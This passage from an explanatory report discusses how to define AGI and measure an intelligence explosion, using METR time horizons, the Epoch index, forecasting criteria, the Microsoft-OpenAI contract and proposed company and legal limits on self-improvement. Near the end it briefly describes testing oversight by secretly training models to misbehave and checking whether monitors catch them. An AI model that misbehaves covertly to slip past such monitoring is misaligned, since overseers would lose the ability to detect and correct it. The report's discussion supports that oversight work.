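The model also requires a definition of the threshold for AI research described earlier, though not one for general intelligence, because it starts when AI can do the research as well as people can.

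### Time horizons

Efficiency is hard to observe from outside AI companies because they rarely publish how much computing power they use. Outsiders mostly track other proxies, and a doubling means something different for each.

When METR's time horizon doubles, AI systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person twice as long, at the same success rate. The AI needn't work faster, nor must the tasks be twice as hard in any other sense. For example, checking two hundred invoices takes twice as long as checking one hundred, but requires extra patience more than extra intelligence.

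METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year. It estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by less than four in a year, and the second by about seventeen. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time, from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic, are close to four months, which would multiply the horizon by about eight in a year.

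On any of these figures, time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. It is impossible to say whether growth accelerated further in 2026, because the test's tasks are too short to measure the newest models. Ord notes that METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it calls any measurement above that level unreliable.

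### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one number for each AI model. It is at best an interval scale, so "twice the index" has no meaning. As with modern IQ tests, the spacing between scores depends on the statistical model used to compute them.

A gain in points can still be expressed as an increase in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute is multiplied by e (about 2.72). By that estimate, doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15. Better algorithms can substitute for some of the added compute, since they let a company get the same result from fewer computers.

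Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year. Scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Progress on the index thus sped up once, around the same time as growth in METR's time horizons did, and has been steady since.

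### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how coding at the company has changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote their own code. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and later handed whole files to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit programs on their own. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software.

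Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. (Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution.)

When this measure doubles, AI leads twice as large a share of the work. The share can't exceed 100%, so fewer than two more doublings are possible, and the growth rate must fall sharply even if AI comes to lead all of the work. Early growth was also rapid partly because the share started near zero. A rise from 0.5% to 1% doubles the share but still leaves 99% of the work not led by AI.

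A large share doesn't imply a large speed-up either. If AI takes over a fraction s of the work and does it v times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/v}$$

With s at 26%, this factor is 1.35 even if the AI does its part instantly. To double the speed, AI would have to take over at least half the work. This may help explain why Anthropic reports such a steep rise in the share of work led by Claude but has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The formula is only a rough guide, because AI systems can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for and help with work that people still lead.

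### How much AI speeds research up

How much AI speeds up research is the most direct proxy for the feedback loop. If this speed-up doubles, people and AI together make the same progress in half the time. Measuring it requires knowing how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

One method is to ask researchers how much more productive AI makes them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's own staff reported a gain of about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues had found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, so there was little sign of a speed-up at first. Another method is to count output. The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold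 between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean they made eight times as much progress.

METR has also tried to compare AI with people by the cost of a research result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions.

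This measure has a clear advantage over a survey, because timing the training shows whether it got faster. It also measures results rather than effort. But speeding up the training of a small model by another 1%, after people have already improved it 82 times, is an unusual kind of research. An AI could be bad at it but good at finding new approaches, or the reverse.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

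Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these proxies to test the loop as a whole. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and computers. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for what this report calls singular growth.)

Their test follows a small improvement around the loop. Suppose the algorithms become 1% more efficient. By the estimate above, this raises the best model's Epoch score by about 0.065 points. The better model then increases the amount of effective research, and the extra research makes the algorithms more efficient again. If the original 1% comes back as more than 1%, the loop sustains its own acceleration. As a formula, the condition is

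$$6.5\times u\times\rho>1$$

where u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point and ρ is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues set ρ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then needs u to be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

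To estimate the real figure, they take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 and assume that AI's contribution rose over that range from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Spread evenly, that gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop probably isn't strong enough yet, although it seems to be getting stronger.

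This test doesn't depend on whether the Epoch index measures intelligence, or on the index's units. If Epoch multiplied every score by ten, a 1% gain in efficiency would add ten times as many points, but each point would correspond to a tenth as much research, so the two changes would cancel out. The index only has to link efficiency to research effort, and a different index that linked them equally well would give the same answer. The objection that nobody can define "twice as intelligent" therefore doesn't apply to this calculation.

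The inputs are much more open to doubt. The figure of 9% per point is an average over more than a year. If all the gain had come from the last 8 points and none from the first 8, the recent figure would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles ρ and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed.

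Other corrections go the opposite way. The fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and it describes the work of engineers, while research also needs computers for experiments. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. The inputs to research may therefore now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower ρ and raise the threshold. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. They would like AI companies to publish more of the missing figures, such as how research spending divides between staff, experiments and AI labour.

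### Different answers for the same months

Between February and August 2026, the share of research led by Claude rose at least 26-fold, which, taken alone, would suggest that AI progress was exploding. Over the same period, the Epoch index rose at about the same rate as in 2025, and METR's time horizon had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. All three measurements could be accurate.

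These measures cover different stages of the loop. Anthropic's share and OpenAI's computing figure concern what goes into research, while the Epoch index concerns the models that come out. A factory that hands a quarter of its assembly line to robots doesn't necessarily make more cars, because the paint shop may not keep up. The index also lags behind research, since a discovery made in July affects it only after a company has trained, tested and released a model that uses it. The steady index of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how research was going that summer.

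Even a perfect measure of speed wouldn't show whether the feedback loop was responsible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the first. According to the paper, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, much as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying chips rapidly.

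Anyone asking whether AI is accelerating has to specify which quantity they mean. Explaining an acceleration also requires measuring how the different quantities affect one another. A rise in one proxy is evidence for an intelligence explosion only to the extent that it predicts a rise in the others.

### From a proxy to broad capability

An intelligence explosion is supposed to make AI far better than humans at most intellectual work, and none of these proxies measures that directly. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in efficiency includes only the narrow ones. So AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while its medical advice or negotiating judgement improved slowly.

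They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Developers can most easily train AI on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making a program run faster. A computer can't check whether a school reform was wise. Good training data may also be scarce for work that people rarely write down.

To infer broad capability from efficiency, we have to assume that each gain in efficiency adds as much broad capability as the last one did. This is a measurable version of Chalmers's premise that the ability that explodes must be correlated with the abilities people care about. There is some evidence for this assumption, since the Epoch index has risen in nearly a straight line as training compute was multiplied many times over. But the index is made from tests, which tend to use questions with answers that are easy to mark, so it could miss the abilities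 that were falling behind.

The other proxies also need assumptions. Time horizons indicate broad capability only if METR's tasks, which are mostly computer work with a clear goal, are a fair sample of intellectual work. The share of research that Claude leads is a good proxy only if it includes the difficult parts, such as deciding what to investigate, and not just a growing number of routine experiments. Faster engineering is a good proxy only if it makes research as a whole faster.

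A narrow acceleration can also be brief. Suppose AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI made that process free, training would cost half as much, and the gains would stop there. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of the work than others. During a growth spurt, a graph of efficiency could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

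A narrow acceleration could also become broad. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that works only to raise benchmark scores but discovers how to make AI learn new skills from very few examples while in use. Progress could then spread quickly to the kinds of work where it had lagged, and a forecast based on the old relationship between efficiency and broad capability would be much too low.

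## When is an exact definition needed for a forecast or a rule?

A rough understanding of general intelligence may be good enough for an argument about the future, but settling a bet requires a definition with a clear threshold. If someone predicts AGI by the end of 2032, somebody will eventually have to decide whether the prediction came true. Courts and regulators face the same problem when a contract or law refers to AGI. In each case, the threshold is best set before anyone knows whom it will favour.

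### How a forecasting site defines AGI

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one asks when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system. An early copy of it, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, gives its full criteria. The harder one asks about the first "general" system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money prediction market, copies its criteria.

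| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | score 90% on a test of common sense, and reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths exam | average 90% on exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each |
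| Other skills | explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | none | assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Who can do all this | a typical college-educated person, easily | at least some people |

In both cases a single system has to do everything, so a developer can't just bundle several specialised programs together. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its own reasoning on an exam question.

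These criteria are far easier to check than "everything a typical adult can do", but their details can matter in ways that have little to do with intelligence. For example, the SAT criterion requires that the weakly general system had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which probably includes more than ten, so a model could answer every question correctly and still fail the criterion.

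As with Kurzweil's standard, the last condition to be met determines the date. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was October 2027. By late July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, although AI had improved a great deal. The forecast may have moved because forecasters had come to doubt that anyone would bother to build and test a system that met all the conditions at once.

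Even these criteria leave some decisions to people. If there is a dispute about the weakly general system, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. But they decide only whether a system met the criteria, which is a much smaller job than deciding what general intelligence is.

### Different dates, different questions

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, the 2032 forecast from Metaculus's harder question and a 2050 forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute each use a different standard, so they don't answer the same question.

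The two Metaculus questions show how much a standard can matter. In late July 2026, the median forecast for the general system was October 2032, about four years later than for the weakly general one. Both forecasts come from the same site, and probably from many of the same people, so most of the gap presumably reflects the criteria. (The forecasters' uncertainty about either date is larger than the gap. In February 2025, the middle half of their forecast for the weakly general system stretched from December 2025 to March 2032.)

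Manifold's traders use the same criteria as the harder Metaculus question, but they are a different and much smaller group. Their expected date is 2036, which is also about four years later than the Metaculus date, even though the definition is the same.

However, some of that gap may arise because Metaculus gives a median, while an expected date is an average. A small chance of a very late date raises an average a lot. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI in 2030 and a 40% chance of AGI in 2050 has a median of 2030 but an average of 2038.

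The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts, set a much harder standard for the forecasts it published in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To meet it, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. Both groups answered the same question, so the three-year difference comes from their judgments rather than from the definition.

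The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For an expert who held both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be

$$0.8\times 0.5=0.4$$

so this expert would think it more likely than not that there would be no AGI by 2050. Anyone who compares 2050 with Metaculus's 2032 is therefore comparing different standards, different people and different assumptions. To find out how much the standard contributes, researchers would have to ask the same people both questions.

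Forecasters can treat an intelligence explosion in the same way, by asking how long AI will take to get from one threshold to another. In February 2025, Metaculus linked to a forecast of 42.2 months between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Such a forecast needs two defined thresholds, but no scale of intelligence. The result still depends on where the thresholds are set. If the rule about SAT papers delayed the official date of weak AGI by a year, the recorded gap would shrink to about 30 months, and the explosion would look faster even though no AI had improved more quickly.

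### A contract that depended on AGI

For years, Microsoft could have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, as Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains. The declaration could have been worth billions of dollars, so OpenAI had a financial reason to make it early and Microsoft had one to dispute it.

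OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). That works as a mission statement, but lawyers could dispute much of its wording. "Most" work could mean most occupations, hours or wages. A system might outperform the average accountant but not a good one, or it might outperform the average one only when someone checks its figures.

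In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant can understand this test much better than the charter's definition, but it measures something else. A company might earn $100 billion from an unremarkable chatbot that showed advertisements to billions of people. A system that could do any job would fail if competition drove its price down to its cost. (The word "could" also leaves room for argument, since someone has to estimate profits that the systems have not yet earned.)

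Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. The panel doesn't make the definition clearer, but it takes the final decision away from the two companies with money at stake.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause from their contract, along with the panel. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that this term doesn't depend on technological progress. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft end in 2030 whether or not AGI exists by then. Exame adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI. When Greg Brockman said five months after the change that for him "we are there", his remark started an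 argument but did not affect the contract.

The companies could replace the definition with a date because they mainly wanted to know who would own what, and for how long. A government that wants to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion can't use a date so easily, since nobody knows when the danger will begin.

### Rules about AI research

AI companies' safety rules have dealt with this problem by setting thresholds for how well AI can do research or how much it speeds research up. In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, the highest threshold for self-improvement was either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of model produced in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. The 2025 editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for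 an AI that could fully automate the work of the company's entry-level remote researchers, and a higher one for an AI that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

These thresholds concern either a kind of work or a rate of progress, so nobody has to measure general intelligence to apply them. An AI could cross them and still be unable to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

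They do need a baseline, though, and the choice of baseline can change the verdict. If the baseline is two generations of model released five months apart, a fifth of that time is one month. If the two generations were released two years apart, a fifth is nearly five months. Judging "similar progress" also requires a way to decide whether the step from one new model to the next is as large as the step between the old ones.

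It may be even harder to decide how much of the progress AI caused, since nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without it. A rule could avoid this difficulty by counting all progress, on the ground that faster progress leaves people less time to prepare for new dangers, whatever causes it. But then progress that came from a large purchase of chips could cross a threshold meant to detect a feedback loop.

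In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests principles for a law instead of a company policy. One of his proposals is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next leading models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

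The length of the wait is clear. "Much more capable" is less clear, because it requires a way to rank models and some idea of how big a gap counts, and new models are often better at some things and worse at others. The exemption could also cause disputes. If an AI finds a bug that has been crashing training runs, it has helped both safety researchers and those who want to build a stronger model. An inspector could decide such cases using examples and precedents, as tax inspectors do with dinners claimed as business expenses.

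Amodei also prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than to cap computing power. Inspectors could measure computing power quite precisely, but a company with better algorithms could build a dangerous model under the cap. Capability thresholds are closer to what people worry about, but someone has to define them, and Amodei leaves that to the agency without proposing any values.

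Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he gives a hypothetical case in which AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once full self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would delay it by only 84 days, and even six waits of 90 days would delay it by only about a year and a half. Häggström thinks companies should stop altogether, so better wording of the rule would not satisfy him.

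### A limit on intelligence itself

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a rule that uses a measure of intelligence, or something close to one. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants to track progress with perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

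Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

so lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

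OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training models to predict text, and that the other techniques mostly harness it. He also published OpenAI's own scores. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that they come from passages of the company's internal code that it had kept out of training:

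| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

(The last column is a calculation from the scores. It assumes natural logarithms and uses a geometric mean.)

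The models that scored 37% and 47% differ enormously in what they can do, although the gap between their scores sounds modest. The table therefore can't show how many times more intelligent the later model is. But inspectors don't need to know that to enforce a limit. If companies agreed never to train a model that scored below 0.70 on a particular set of text, an inspector could check whether they had complied, just as a police officer can enforce a speed limit without knowing how dangerous each extra mile per hour is.

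Perplexity also has an advantage over tests of particular abilities. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If dangerous abilities tend to appear at certain scores, companies could stop before reaching those scores.

Pachocki admits several weaknesses. Companies train and test their models on different data, and Microsoft's head of AI objects that their perplexity scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve, since some text is impossible to predict. Reasoning at length before answering can also make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. This last weakness is serious for a rule, because a company could stay within the limit for years while its systems got better at designing their successors.

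Measuring a model "relative to people" also requires putting people on the same scale. Researchers could ask programmers to guess the next token in OpenAI's code, but a programmer who guessed badly might still write excellent software. Perplexity could at best rank AI models against one another, and only if companies agreed on the text. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls it a "very deep question" how much smarter than people society should allow AI to become. Without a scale that includes people, the question is also unclear, and an inspector could not use an answer such as "twice as smart".

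OpenAI's better idea is to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. People could test this without knowing how intelligent the model is. For example, one team could secretly train models to misbehave and see how often another team caught them. But OpenAI hasn't yet turned the idea into a rule. Pachocki wants developers to stop at a common limit until their ability to monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

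### Should people stop using the term AGI?

Some people would like to drop the term "AGI" altogether. In a published exchange with Andrew Conner, the blogger Milan argues that the term is too poorly specified to be useful, because AI is already superhuman at many things and far worse than people at many others. He finds it odd that so many people now concede this but still discuss when AGI will arrive.

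Conner compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution. Machines soon became far better than people at digging holes and moving earth, but people still do much of the work of making clothes. He thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks in general.

People can misunderstand each other when they use the term "AGI" without defining it. Two researchers might agree on what AI systems will be able to do in each of the next twenty years, yet one says AGI is already here and the other says it is fifteen years away, because they define it differently. Two others might both predict AGI in 2032 without noticing that one means a machine that can do an office worker's job and the other means a machine that can do anything any human can.

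Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the choice of definition could change how governments apply policies that mention AGI. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, said it was "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all the definitions.

But a vague word can still be useful. According to Mitchell, "artificial general intelligence" became popular around 2000 among researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks, such as chess, and had lost sight of the original goal of broadly capable machines. They couldn't define that goal exactly, but the term helped them find one another and discuss it. If they had first had to agree on a list of tasks and a pass mark for each, they might never have started. (Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term less fondly.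 She thinks it unfairly implied that everyone else's research was frivolous, although some of that research later helped to make AI more capable.)

People who give up the term also tend to need a replacement. Conner thinks it is meaningful to say that AI is "better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks", and to plan for that, even though he expects the boundary to stay fuzzy and thinks we might not notice the day it happens. His phrase is at least as vague as many definitions of AGI, since it doesn't specify the tasks or how many exceptions "nearly" allows. It is still clear enough for a government that wants to start thinking about unemployment. But if that government wanted to pay a benefit to everyone in a job that AI does better than people, it would have to say which jobs those are and who decides.
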